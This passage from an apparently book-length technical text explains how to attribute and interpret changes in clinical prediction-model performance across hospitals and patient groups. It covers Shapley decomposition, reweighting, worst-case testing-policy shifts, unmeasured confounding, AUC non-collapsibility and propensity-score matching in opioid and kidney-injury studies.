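| Midwest | Midwest | 0.114 | 0 |
| South | Midwest | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| Midwest | South | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| South | South | 0.190 | 0.076 |

Changing the age distribution adds 0.036 if it happens first, but 0.060 if the risks have already changed, because the extra older patients are then the ones for whom the predictions are wrong. The *Shapley value* averages over the possible orders. Age receives (0.036 + 0.060) / 2 = 0.048, and the risk of death receives (0.016 + 0.040) / 2 = 0.028. With only two factors, this is the same compromise that Kitagawa made when she averaged both groups' weights. With n factors, the share of factor d is

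share(d) = (1/n) Σ_C [v(C with d) − v(C)] / (n−1 choose |C|)

where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain d, and |C| is the number of factors in C. The shares always add up to the total change. If the true distributions are known, a factor that is the same in both regions receives nothing.

Nobody has records from the hybrid populations, so the method imitates them by weighting Midwestern patients. Suppose there are 1,000 records from each region in the example. Of the older patients, 200 are Midwestern and 500 are Southern, so a classifier that guesses the region from age would put an older patient's odds of being Southern at 500 to 200. Each older Midwesterner therefore counts 2.5 times, and each younger one counts 500/800 = 0.625 times. (If the two datasets differ in size, one also has to divide by the overall odds.)

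For a factor that depends on other variables, the method uses two classifiers. One sees the variable and its parents in the graph, and the other sees only the parents:

weight = odds(South | variable, parents) / odds(South | parents)

For an older patient who died, the odds are 250 to 60 with the outcome included and 500 to 200 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a weight of 1.67, which is the ratio of the two regions' death rates, 50% and 30%. Multiplying the weights for the two factors changes both at once, so each older Midwesterner who died counts about 4.2 times. Reweighting works only for kinds of patients who appear in the Midwestern data.

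The classifiers need a lot of data. In a simulation with known answers, the correct share for the outcome factor was 0.169, but the typical error in the estimate was about 0.18 with 1,000 records, larger than the share, and about 0.04 with 50,000. Zhang and colleagues use three quarters of the available records to train the classifiers, so in the intensive-care study the classifiers would have been trained on fewer than 200 Southern patients. The simulation used different variables, so its errors don't carry over directly, but I would be wary of an interpretation that depends on whether the share for age is 25% or 35%.

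### Retraining with more older patients

When a large share of a performance change is attributed to age, the natural response is to collect more data from older people. Zhang and colleagues added older Midwestern patients to the training data and fitted a new model. Performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the Midwestern and Southern data together or on the Southern data alone, because there were so few Southern patients.

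That result is useful to a hospital with a failing model, but it is weak evidence about age itself because the added patients differed from the younger ones in much more than age. Adding them would also have improved a model that had seen too few frail patients, or too few with failing kidneys. The 36.6% and the 29.5% also measure different things, because retraining changes the model, while the attribution keeps the model fixed and changes the patients.

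### What the share for age includes

The method assumes that the evaluator knows the causal graph and that the data include every variable in it. Zhang and colleagues list relaxing the second assumption as future work. A variable must be recorded, but it doesn't have to be an input to the model. In one of their simulations, the relationship between the outcome and a background variable changed. The model didn't use that variable, but the data included it, and the method attributed the loss correctly. Without that variable in the data, the same change would have looked like a change in how the model's inputs depend on the outcome.

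Let a be age and u an unrecorded trait such as frailty, and let m(a,u) be the model's average squared error for patients with those values. Write P₀ for the Midwest and P₁ for the South. If age is the first factor to change, the Brier score rises by

Σₐ [P₁(a) − P₀(a)] Σᵤ P₀(u|a) m(a,u)

The inner sum uses P₀(u|a), the distribution of frailty among Midwesterners of each age. Reweighting by age does not change that distribution, so overall frailty rises with the number of older patients.

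Suppose the average squared error is 0.25 for frail patients and 0.10 for everyone else, whatever their age. In the Midwest, 20% of younger and 60% of older patients are frail, so the Brier score is 0.13 for the younger group and 0.19 for the older one. When the proportion of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the overall score rises from 0.142 to 0.160. The method attributes the entire increase of 0.018 to age, although equally frail patients have the same expected error at any age.

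The attribution becomes harder to interpret if frailty also differs between the regions at a given age. If 80% of older Southerners are frail, the Southern Brier score is 0.175, and the total increase is 0.033. All of this increase comes from frailty, which does not appear in the results. The Shapley calculation instead assigns 0.0225 to age and 0.0105 to whichever other factors capture the regional difference, such as the risk of death given the recorded variables.

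Frailty is mostly a consequence of ageing, so it is a mediator here. Other unrecorded traits could be confounders. For example, older patients in these Midwestern hospitals might more often live in rural areas and arrive by transfer after a smaller hospital has begun treatment. The share attributed to age would then include the effect of the transfers. The 29.5% is not the feature effect of age, because it also includes the effects of age on recorded variables such as kidney function. These effects are included because the hybrid population keeps the Midwestern relationship between age and laboratory results.

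Zhang and colleagues write that the result confirms the validity of their attributions on a known shift. They knew the ages had changed because they had removed patients to change them, but removing older patients also removed those patients' frailty and medical histories from the data. The paper also classes eICU among its datasets without a known ground truth, so there is no correct share to compare with 29.5%. A stricter test would remove patients according to another recorded variable, such as their level of consciousness, and then hide that variable from the method. If age received a large share, the evaluators would know that it was a proxy for something else.

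### When a hospital wants the combined quantity

Reweighting records by age estimates the combined effect of age and the unmeasured factors that accompany it, which may be what a hospital with an ageing local population wants. If its additional older patients resemble the older patients it already treats, they will be similarly frail and arrive through the same referral routes, so a forecast should include the effects of those factors. The combined estimate is also a reasonable guide to which patients are missing from the training data.

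The forecast fails if older patients start arriving by a different route. Suppose the hospital in the example agrees to take patients from nursing homes, 90% of whom are frail. The model's Brier score for these patients would be 0.235, compared with the 0.19 the hospital would expect from its existing older patients.

The combined quantity is also the wrong measure for deciding whether the model handles age badly. If frailty were responsible for the change in performance, changing how the model uses age would address the wrong variable.

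### Changing how doctors order tests

An evaluator can also ask how a model would perform if medical practice changed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, studied a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its inputs include blood test results and whether a doctor ordered the tests. Doctors order more tests for patients who seem ill, so the order itself is informative, and the model might do worse in a hospital that tests people more freely.

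Their method divides the variables into three sets. Z contains the variables whose distribution must stay the same, here demographics and whether the patient has sepsis. W contains the variable that may change given Z, here the test order. V contains everything else. The distribution of the records is then

P(Z) × P(W|Z) × P(V|W,Z)

and the method replaces only the middle term. To find a harmful replacement, it searches for the worst-performing subsample that contains a chosen share k of the patients. Let μ(W,Z) be the model's average loss among patients with given values of W and Z, and let h(W,Z) be the probability of keeping such a patient. The search is

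```
maximise     E[h(W,Z) μ(W,Z)] / k
subject to   E[h(W,Z) | Z] = k   for every value of Z
```

Under the constraint, the search must select the same fraction of patients from every combination of demographics and sepsis status, so it cannot lower the model's measured performance just by selecting older people. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let the distribution of all the features change, the subsample on which the model performed worst had a very different age distribution from the full data.

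For example, suppose that 73 of 100 sick patients and 27 of 100 healthy patients had a test, and that the model makes most of its mistakes on untested sick patients and tested healthy ones. For k = 50%, the search keeps 50 patients from each group. It takes all 27 untested sick patients and 23 of the tested ones, and all 27 tested healthy patients and 23 of the untested ones. Half the subsample is still sick, but the testing rate has fallen from 73% to 46% among the sick and risen from 27% to 54% among the healthy.

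### Sepsis in two hospitals

The sepsis data came from 278,947 emergency department visits to Hospital A over four years, and sepsis occurred in 2.1% of them. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and evaluated it on 10,000 patients they had held back. They then compared the accuracy they had predicted with the model's actual accuracy at Hospital B, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A.

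The worst subsample containing 39% of Hospital A's patients had a 23% ordering rate. The model's accuracy in that subsample was roughly equal to its accuracy at Hospital B and well within the confidence interval, so even this doubling of the ordering rate caused only a small loss. In smaller subsamples, where the model did worse, test orders were less and less correlated with sepsis. The paper concludes from this that the model would deteriorate in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

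The agreement is encouraging, but it does not establish that test ordering caused the loss at Hospital B. The worst case is a lower limit on performance, and most hospitals with a 23% ordering rate should do better. Hospital B would match it only if its doctors ordered tests in nearly the most harmful pattern the search could find, or if something else also differed.

The hospitals also differed in how often sepsis occurred. According to the paper's appendix, the rate was 2.1% of visits at Hospital A and 2.8% at Hospital B. A model that never predicted sepsis would therefore be right 97.9% of the time at A and 97.2% at B, a drop of 0.7 points that doesn't depend on test orders. The search holds the frequency of sepsis fixed, so it cannot account for this drop. Accuracy is also a poor measure for such a rare condition, because missed cases barely affect it.

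### Limiting the search to plausible changes

The worst subsample may describe a hospital that could not exist. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) show this in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* with a simulation in which half the patients are sick and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, as in the example above. If k is below 27%, the search can select only untested sick patients and tested healthy ones. The result is an estimate of the model's performance in a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

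Thams and colleagues instead describe the change with a small number of parameters. Let π(Z) be the current probability that a doctor tests a patient with characteristics Z. The new probability π′(Z) satisfies

log[π′(Z) / (1 − π′(Z))] = log[π(Z) / (1 − π(Z))] + δ

A positive δ makes tests more common for everyone, and a negative δ makes them less common:

| δ | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested |
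|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 50% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% |

The evaluator can use separate values of δ for sick and healthy patients, or let δ vary with age, and then search within limits that clinicians consider realistic. Since each δ corresponds to one overall testing rate, the evaluator can also express the limits in the more familiar terms of that rate, such as a fall from 20% to 15% of patients tested.

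One could estimate the loss at each δ by reweighting, but a few patients with very large weights can make the estimate unstable. For small changes, Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gδ + ½Hδ²

Here g is the average covariance between the loss and the test order among patients with the same Z. If the model does worse on tested patients than on similar untested ones, g is positive and the approximation predicts that more testing will increase the loss. H describes how the slope changes with δ. Both can be estimated from the existing data, and a computer can quickly find the worst δ within a given distance of zero.

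In the simulation, a small increase in testing slightly improved the model's performance, and a large increase made it worse. Reducing testing hurt performance more than increasing it. In the sepsis study, results were worst where testing was more common. These findings are compatible because the effect of a testing rate depends on which patients are tested.

### When the reason for a test is missing

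Both methods compare tested patients with untested patients who have the same recorded characteristics. If doctors chose whom to test for reasons missing from the records, the two groups also differ in those reasons. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that needing to observe the relevant variables is a limitation. Subbaswamy and colleagues say that their shifts represent a change in medical policy only if there are no unobserved confounders or Z contains enough variables to adjust for them.

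Suppose doctors order laboratory tests more often for older patients, and an evaluator reweights the records to raise the testing rate without holding age fixed. Tested patients now count more, so the reweighted population is older. Thams and colleagues point out that a real change in laboratory testing would not alter anybody's age. The evaluator can notice this problem because age is in the data, but could miss a similar shift in clinicians' concern about their patients, which usually isn't recorded.

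Let u be that concern. After reweighting, its distribution among patients with characteristics Z is

Q(u|Z) = Σ_w Q(w|Z) P(u|w,Z)

where w is whether the patient had a test and Q(w|Z) is the new ordering pattern. If doctors simply started ordering more tests, the distribution would remain P(u|Z). The two are generally different unless concern is unrelated to testing among patients with the same Z.

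In a hypothetical group of sepsis patients of the same age and sex, half look worrying. Doctors test 80% of those and 20% of the rest, or 50% overall. The model detects sepsis in 90% of the worrying cases and 50% of the others, whether or not they are tested. Its sensitivity is therefore 70%, and would stay the same if doctors began testing 90% of these patients.

To imitate the new policy, an evaluator counts each tested patient 1.8 times and each untested patient 0.2 times. Patients who look worrying then make up 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the group, and the estimated sensitivity is 80%. The apparent ten-point improvement comes entirely from giving more weight to patients who look worrying. Among patients without sepsis, the same mistake could lead the evaluator to predict extra false alarms, because the model may also wrongly flag people who look ill enough to test. This matters for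 the sepsis study, where about 98% of the patients did not have sepsis.

That study held only demographics and sepsis status fixed, not vital signs, even though a fever or a fast heartbeat is an obvious reason to order a test. Holding vital signs fixed too would be difficult because an evaluator should only fix what came before the order, and the records gave each vital sign's minimum, maximum and median over a period that could extend beyond it. An evaluator could instead compare vital signs on arrival in the worst subsample with those in the full data. A difference would show that more than the ordering policy had changed, but agreement would not rule out differences in clinicians' concern that vital signs do not capture.

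### Traces of clinical judgment in the records

Recent work suggests that records contain a lot of information about what clinicians already suspect. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. In about 42.9 million hospital stays, models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used full records.

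Another example is an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system. Its AUC was 0.62 when evaluators used all its predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, about the same as guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. A newer version's AUC fell much less, from a range of 0.82 to 0.92 in the ordinary evaluation to a range of 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

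Yang and colleagues warn against treating the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 as the contribution of clinical judgment. Cutting off the predictions at an earlier point also changes which patients are in the evaluation and how common sepsis is among them, and these changes could account for some of the fall.

Reweighting records to simulate a change in test ordering also changes how often other signs of a doctor's concern appear. A worried doctor may order a lactate test, ask for a blood culture and have nurses check the patient more often. When an evaluator gives more weight to patients with a lactate order, all of these become more common in the reweighted data. If a hospital introduced routine lactate testing, however, orders would rise without a corresponding rise in cultures or nursing checks.

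An evaluator could add signs of concern to the fixed set, such as a suspicion of infection in a note written before the order. This should help, but Yang and colleagues note that clinicians document their suspicions inconsistently and sometimes late. An order also doesn't always indicate a particular concern, because some orders are part of routine screening.

### Outcomes that exist only after a test

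Test ordering can also determine which patients have a known outcome. If the model predicts an abnormal blood result, an evaluator can check it only for people who had the blood test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this problem with a change in the mix of patients. Let p(x) and q(x) be the distributions of recorded features in the original and new hospitals, and π(x) the probability that a doctor at the original hospital tests a patient with features x. Under their assumptions, the model's expected loss in the new hospital is

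average over original patients of [q(x)/p(x)] × [T/π(x)] × loss

where T is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest. The first weight adjusts for the different patients in the new hospital. The second makes each tested patient also represent similar people without a test. Their preferred estimator adds a model of the expected loss to make the result less sensitive to errors in the weights.

Ulichney and Coston applied it to eICU, the same database as in the mortality study. They trained models at one hospital to predict four abnormal findings, including raised troponin, a sign of heart muscle damage, and estimated the models' errors at three others. For another marker of heart problems, the combined correction gave a much higher estimated error at two of the hospitals than adjusting for testing alone. They could not check which estimate was closer to the truth, because the untested patients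 have no results.

The correction assumes that testing is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same recorded features, which in this study were demographics, admission characteristics and the type of intensive-care unit. This assumption seems doubtful because a doctor who orders a troponin test has probably also heard about chest pain or seen an ECG. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the assumption can fail when testing decisions depend on unmeasured severity. In their simulations, every estimator became more biased as an unobserved variable more strongly influenced both testing and outcomes, although the combined correction was among the best when the influence was mild or moderate.

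Suppose that half the patients with a given record worry their doctors. Of these worrying patients, 60% have raised troponin and 90% have the test. Of the other patients, 10% have raised troponin and 30% have the test. The true rate of raised troponin is 35%, but the rate among tested patients is 47.5%, an error of 12.5 percentage points. Weighting by the probability of a test does not help, because every patient with this record has the same estimated probability, 60%, and so receives the same weight.

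A model that correctly predicted a 35% risk would appear to underestimate the risk. If the hospital then began testing everyone, the observed rate would fall to 35% and the model would appear well calibrated, even though neither the model nor the patients had changed. To check for this in advance, the hospital could test a random sample of the patients its doctors would normally not test.

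## Matching patients in opioid and kidney injury models

Matching can drop patients, whereas reweighting keeps them all and changes how much each one counts. To match patients, the evaluator pairs each patient in one group with a patient in the other who has similar recorded characteristics, and drops everyone left over. If a performance gap comes from the mix of patients, it should shrink in the matched sample.

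In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested their model, which predicts which patients will keep filling opioid prescriptions for months after surgery. It performed better in Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the data, than in White patients. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they used matching to investigate the gap.

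### Two opioid models

The data come from the Michigan Genomics Initiative, a University of Michigan research collection that enrols people around the time of an operation. Ladhania and colleagues used the records of 24,040 patients who had surgery between January 2015 and July 2018, including 21,482 White patients and 1,175 Black patients. A patient counted as a persistent user if they filled opioid prescriptions around the operation or in the next three months, and then filled at least one more between 91 and 180 days after discharge. By this definition, 26% of Black patients and 20% of White patients were persistent users.

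The model is a logistic regression that uses demographic, clinical and patient-reported information. On held-out data from later patients, its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.97) and 0.86 for White patients (0.85 to 0.88). The difference before rounding was 0.066 (p = 0.004). This was surprising because models often do worse in small groups, which contribute little to training, and because earlier research had found that Black patients have poorer access to opioid treatment.

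Ladhania and colleagues refitted a second published model, originally built on insurance claims, to the Michigan data to see whether the result was specific to one model. The second model uses boosted decision trees to predict new persistent opioid use among the 11,508 patients who had filled no opioid prescription between a year and a month before surgery. Its AUC was 0.71 in Black patients (0.59 to 0.82) and 0.59 in White patients (0.55 to 0.62).

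The second gap was nearly twice as large as the first but was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). The test data included only 2,749 patients of all races. If Black patients were as common there as in the whole cohort, there were about 116, of whom about 15 became persistent users. Persistent use was equally common in both races in this cohort, at 13%, so a difference in its frequency cannot explain the second gap.

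### Why the AUC depends on the patients

Suppose predictions are perfectly calibrated in two groups, so that 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome, and likewise for every other risk. In the first group, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 90%. In the second, half have a risk of 40% and half have a risk of 60%.

In the first group, 90% of the patients who have the outcome come from the high-risk half, and 90% of those who don't come from the low-risk half. If an evaluator picks one patient of each kind at random, the patient with the outcome has the higher score in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, and the two tie in 18%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.90. In the second group, the patient with the outcome has the higher score in 36% of cases and the two tie in 48%, so the AUC is 0.60. Both sets of predictions are as accurate as the patients' risks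 allow.

For any calibrated model, the AUC depends only on how the risks are distributed:

AUC = ½ + D / [4π(1 − π)]

π is the average risk, and D is the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen patients. D is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the first group and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in the second. With an average risk of 50% in both, the denominator is 1, so the formula again gives 0.90 and 0.60. A group whose members have very different risks has a high AUC because its members are easy to rank.

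The Black patients in the Michigan data were such a group. On a scale from 0 to 10, the middle half of them reported pain away from the surgical site between 0 and 6, compared with 0 to 4 for White patients. This pain is closely related to the outcome, since the median score was 4 among persistent users and 1 among everyone else. Black patients' predicted risks also varied more. Ladhania and colleagues cite a precedent in criminal justice, where risk tools have had higher AUCs in women because the women's crimes and sentences varied more. They argue that the group with the lower AUC may even be better off, because it is preferable to be in a population where nearly everyone is at low risk.

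A similar pattern may explain some performance gaps between age groups. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a model of death among intensive-care patients had an AUC of 0.95 for ages 18 to 49 and 0.85 for ages 80 and over, and the audit flagged the older group. Many younger patients in intensive care have a very low risk of death and a few are plainly dying, while most patients over 80 are somewhere in between. The lower AUC might come from a weakness in the model, or from older patients being harder to rank because their risks are more alike.

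Audits that pass or fail a model based on its AUC gap cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) passed a readmission model because no gap between subgroups exceeded 0.05. The first opioid model would fail under that rule.

### The AUC of a group and of its subgroups

A performance measure is *collapsible* if its value in a whole group is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Sensitivity is collapsible, so if a model detects 90% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones, its overall sensitivity must be between 60% and 90%. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* explains that the AUC is a statistic about pairs of patients. The two patients in a pair may come from different subgroups, so the AUC is *non-collapsible*.

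Let A(u,v) be the probability that a patient with the outcome from subgroup u scores above a patient without it from subgroup v, with ties counting as half. Then

AUC = Σᵤ Σᵥ P(u | outcome) P(v | no outcome) A(u,v)

The terms with u = v are the subgroup AUCs. The other terms compare patients across subgroups, and they can dominate the total. For example, the group with risks of 10% and 90% can be split by risk into two subgroups. Everyone in a subgroup has the same score, so the AUC is 0.50 in each subgroup but 0.90 in the whole group.

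A second group might have the same two risks and the same model, but with only 10% of patients at high risk and 90% at low risk. The AUC in this group would be 0.74, so comparing the two groups directly would show a gap of 0.16. Comparing only patients at the same risk level would give an AUC of 0.50 in both groups and no gap. Dropping low-risk patients from the second group until its mix matched the first would give 0.90 in both groups, while matching the first group to the second would give 0.74 in both.

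The AUCs from stratified and matched analyses therefore measure different things. Stratifying by a variable that predicts the outcome removes much of the variation the model uses to rank people, so the AUC tends to fall in every group. A smaller gap between strata could partly reflect this general fall. Matching keeps the variation within each group and makes it similar in both.

### What matching did to the gap

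Ladhania and colleagues had too many variables to match on each one exactly, so they matched on a *propensity score*, the probability e(x) that a patient with recorded characteristics x is Black. They estimated it with logistic regression and paired each Black patient in the test data with the White patient whose score was closest, using each White patient at most once. They also ran a version with two White patients for each Black patient.

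Two people with the same propensity score may look quite different. One might be younger and the other might have more pain. But if the score is correct, everyone with a score of 0.1 has a 10% chance of being Black whatever their individual characteristics, so those characteristics carry no further information about race:

P(x | e, Black) = P(x | e, White)

Matching then balances the recorded characteristics across the matched sample as a whole, but it balances unrecorded ones only to the extent that they correlate with the recorded ones.

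The matching variables were all the predictors in both models, plus gender. Education was the share of adults in the patient's neighbourhood without a high-school degree. By that description, a broader neighbourhood disadvantage score, which differed between the races, was not among the variables. Balance improved after matching, and the results for the first model were as follows:

| White patients | AUC in White patients | AUC in Black patients | Gap |
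|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.066 |
| Matched, one per Black patient | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.94) | 0.93 | about 0.05 |
| Matched, two per Black patient | 0.89 (0.86 to 0.93) | 0.93 | about 0.04 |

Neither matched gap was statistically significant, partly because matching discards most of the White patients, which makes any difference harder to detect. In the one-to-one comparison, the published confidence intervals imply a standard error of roughly 0.036 for the difference between the races. The original gap of 0.066 would be only 1.8 standard errors, so it would probably have lost significance even if matching had not changed it. With two White patients for each Black patient, the standard error is about 0.029, and a gap of 0.066 would still have been significant.

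The estimates are more informative than the p-values. The gap shrank by about 30% in one version and 45% in the other. More than half of it therefore remained in both, although Ladhania and colleagues write that differences in baseline characteristics are enough to explain much of the disparity. The shrinkage is also uncertain, because the rise in the White AUC from 0.86 to 0.89 is less than two standard errors. One could test it by drawing many random, unmatched sets of White patients of the same size and counting how often their AUC reached 0.89.

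*KAISEN* (2026), which examines an auditing tool for clinical risk models, gives three possible explanations for a clean audit, all of which produce the same printed result: there is no disparity, the test used the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small.

Some of the other evidence supports patient mix as the explanation. The gap also shrank in the second model, and when Ladhania and colleagues retrained the models on matched data. They calculated six further measures for the first model, including sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive predictions that were correct. Five favoured Black patients before matching, and the gaps in these narrowed afterwards. Specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model classifies as negative) was lower in Black patients. A shared threshold would produce this combination of higher sensitivity and lower specificity in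 a group with higher predicted risks.

The predicted risks of matched White patients also had a distribution more like that of the Black patients. This had to happen if the matching worked, because predicted risk is calculated entirely from the predictors, and the patients were matched on all of them. Ladhania and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the matching captured patients' behaviour as well as their recorded characteristics, because they had not matched on the outcome. But the similarity is only a check on the matching and is not evidence about unrecorded behaviour.

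### Kidney injury among women in two health systems

Ladhania and colleagues contrast their result with a kidney injury study in which, as they describe it, matching did not reduce the difference between the sexes. But that study, *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), matched women in one health system with women in another, not with men. Cao's doctoral dissertation, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (2024), describes the work in a chapter with the same title as the paper.

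The study began with a model from the AI company DeepMind that used the records of 703,782 US veterans to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. About 94% of the veterans were men, so it was unclear how well the model would work in women. DeepMind had not released the model, and Cao and colleagues built an approximate version from the records of 278,813 patients at 118 Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They tested it on other VA patients and on hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women.

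For kidney injury of any severity, the model did about equally well in women and men at Michigan, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84. For severe injury, the AUC was lower in women than in men at both Michigan (0.76 and 0.83) and the VA (0.71 and 0.84).

A shortage of women in the training data seemed the likely explanation for the model's worse performance in women, so Cao and colleagues continued training it on Michigan patients, which added 10 decision trees to the original 160. The AUC for severe injury at Michigan rose to 0.86 in women and 0.89 in men. But at the VA it was now 0.69 in women and 0.83 in men, a slightly larger gap than before.

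Perhaps women at the VA were a different kind of patient. They were older than the women at Michigan (58 against 55 on average), fewer were White (59% against 81%), and far fewer had heart failure (6.5% against 23%). Security rules kept the two datasets on separate computers, so Cao and colleagues could not pair individual patients. They resampled the Michigan women until four summary figures resembled those of the VA women: average age and the shares who were White, had chronic kidney disease and had heart failure. They then compared the updated model's AUC in the three sets of women:

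| Outcome | Michigan women | Michigan women resembling VA women | VA women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury | 0.854 | 0.840 | 0.789 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.743 |
| Stage 3 or worse (severe) | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.691 |
| Dialysis | 0.940 | 0.977 | 0.893 |

Matching closed about a fifth of the gap between the health systems for the two milder outcomes and none of it for severe injury. Cao concludes that differences in medical practice are a more likely explanation than differences between the patients.

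That conclusion rests on matching only four characteristics, and matching their averages controls for them only weakly. After matching, the standard deviation of age was still 18 years among the Michigan women and 15 among the VA women. The wider spread of ages at Michigan probably means a wider spread of risks, which would raise the AUC there for the reason given earlier.

The heart failure variable also meant different things in the two systems. A condition counted if it appeared in records from the year before admission at the VA, or from the current stay at Michigan. This difference may explain some of the gap between 23% and 6.5%. If so, matching the percentages would have selected women who were less alike than they appeared.

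Severe injury was also very rare among the VA women. Only 94 developed it in the whole cohort, so the test data, a fifth of the total, contained about 19. The model predicts every six hours whether an injury will occur in the next 48 hours, so one injury can count as several positive cases. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.69 runs from 0.63 to 0.75, but it treats the predictions as independent. Because the positive cases come from so few women, the true uncertainty must be greater. Cao acknowledges that the small number of events may have distorted the measurement.

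### What a remaining gap can mean

A performance gap that remains after matching may be a feature effect. In Cao's comparison, the shifted feature is the health system, so a feature effect would mean that the model performs worse for the same woman when the VA treats her. This could happen if VA doctors measured her creatinine, a waste product in the blood that indicates kidney function, less often. Cao prefers roughly this explanation.

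An unmeasured confounder could leave the same gap. Women might come to the VA with different illnesses or at a different point in an illness, and this would not be visible in four summary figures. For differences between racial groups, Ladhania and colleagues mention that matching on the available variables might miss income and type of insurance. They suggest comparing patients who received care with everyone eligible for it, to see who is missing.

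Poor fit is harder to rule out than the retraining experiment suggests. The extra training data came from Michigan, so the model learned more about women there. The relationship between the predictors and kidney injury may differ in VA women, and the model had still seen few of them. Testing this would require training a model on many more VA women, and there may not be enough of them.

The labels may also differ in quality. Cao and colleagues identified dialysis from diagnosis, procedure and clinic codes at the VA but only from procedure codes at Michigan. In comparisons of women with men, the definition of kidney injury can also distort the results. A creatinine increase of 0.3 mg/dL is enough for the mildest stage. That is a 43% increase from a baseline of 0.7 but a 23% increase from 1.3, and women usually have lower baseline creatinine than men. According to *Sex Bias in Prediction and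 Diagnosis*, older risk scores treat female sex as a risk factor for kidney injury after heart surgery, while studies based on the current international definition or on administrative data have found it protective.

The opioid outcome is based on filled prescriptions, so a patient in pain whose doctor refuses another prescription counts as having stopped using opioids. If doctors refuse Black patients more often, the same label describes different situations in the two groups, however well the evaluator matches patients.

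These explanations can also offset one another. If the model handled one group worse but that group's unrecorded characteristics made its patients easier to rank, the matched gap could be zero.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Matching on all of a model's predictors holds its inputs fixed. Pfohl and colleagues set out when this, or holding something else fixed, should make a performance gap disappear. Call the variable that the evaluator holds fixed V, and let m be a measure of performance for each patient. For a group a, their method compares two averages:

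T_a = (average of m in group a) − M_a

M_a is an average over the whole population that weights each patient in proportion to the propensity score P(a|V), the probability that someone with their value of V belongs to group a. This weighting gives V the same distribution as in group a. If T_a is zero, the difference in V accounts for the difference in performance.

The comparison population includes group a itself, which makes T_a smaller than a direct comparison of two groups. Writing m_a(v) for the group's average performance at V = v and m_o(v) for everyone else's,

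T_a = Σᵥ P(v|a) [1 − P(a|v)] [m_a(v) − m_o(v)]

This is Kitagawa's feature effect with an extra factor in the middle. In both invented worlds, a model detected 81% of disease in men and 72% in women. Suppose there are equally many diseased men and women, and let V be disease stage. In the first world, only the mix of stages differed between men and women, so T_a for women is zero. In the second, the model was worse for women at each stage, and T_a for women is −4.5 points. This is half of the nine-point feature effect because women make up half of the comparison population.

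If V almost reveals which group a patient belongs to, P(a|v) is close to 1 throughout the group, and the extra factor makes T_a close to zero however badly the model performs there. Pfohl and colleagues note that controlling for the inputs then appears to explain every gap. The gaps only seem explained because there is almost nobody outside the group to compare its members with.

They consider three choices of V: the inputs, the outcome and the model's own risk score. Which one works depends on the causal graph and on whether the model uses group membership as an input. One graph describes a *label shift*, in which the outcome is more common in one group, but patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs in both groups. Another describes a *presentation shift*, in which the outcome is equally common in both groups, but the disease appears differently in each group's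 inputs.

| How the groups differ | Any model that ignores group membership | Best possible model that ignores it | Best possible model that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs | Inputs or risk score | Inputs or risk score |
| Label shift | Outcome | Outcome | Risk score |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None | None | Risk score |

Each cell gives the variable that an evaluator can hold fixed to remove the gap. If a model uses group membership and is not the best possible one, Pfohl and colleagues cannot guarantee any of the three.

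The first row holds because a model that ignores group membership gives the same score to two patients with the same inputs. Under covariate shift, those patients also have the same chance of the outcome, so the model makes the same errors in both groups once the inputs are balanced.

### An unmeasured factor behind the outcome

Balancing the inputs does not balance an unmeasured factor behind the outcome, such as education in the census example.

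Suppose half the patients in each of two groups have severe chronic pain. Those without it have a 10% risk of persistent opioid use. For those with it, the risk is 50% if they have a doctor who regularly prescribes for them and 10% if they don't. Everyone with severe pain in the first group has such a doctor, but only half of those in the second group do, so the average risk among patients with severe pain in the second group is 30%.

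The two groups are perfectly matched on pain, so a model whose only input is pain gives them the same scores. Its AUC is 0.74 in the first group and 0.66 in the second. This gap comes entirely from access to a doctor, and it would disappear if the evaluator could also match on access. Without that match, even a careful evaluator might conclude that the model treats the two groups differently.

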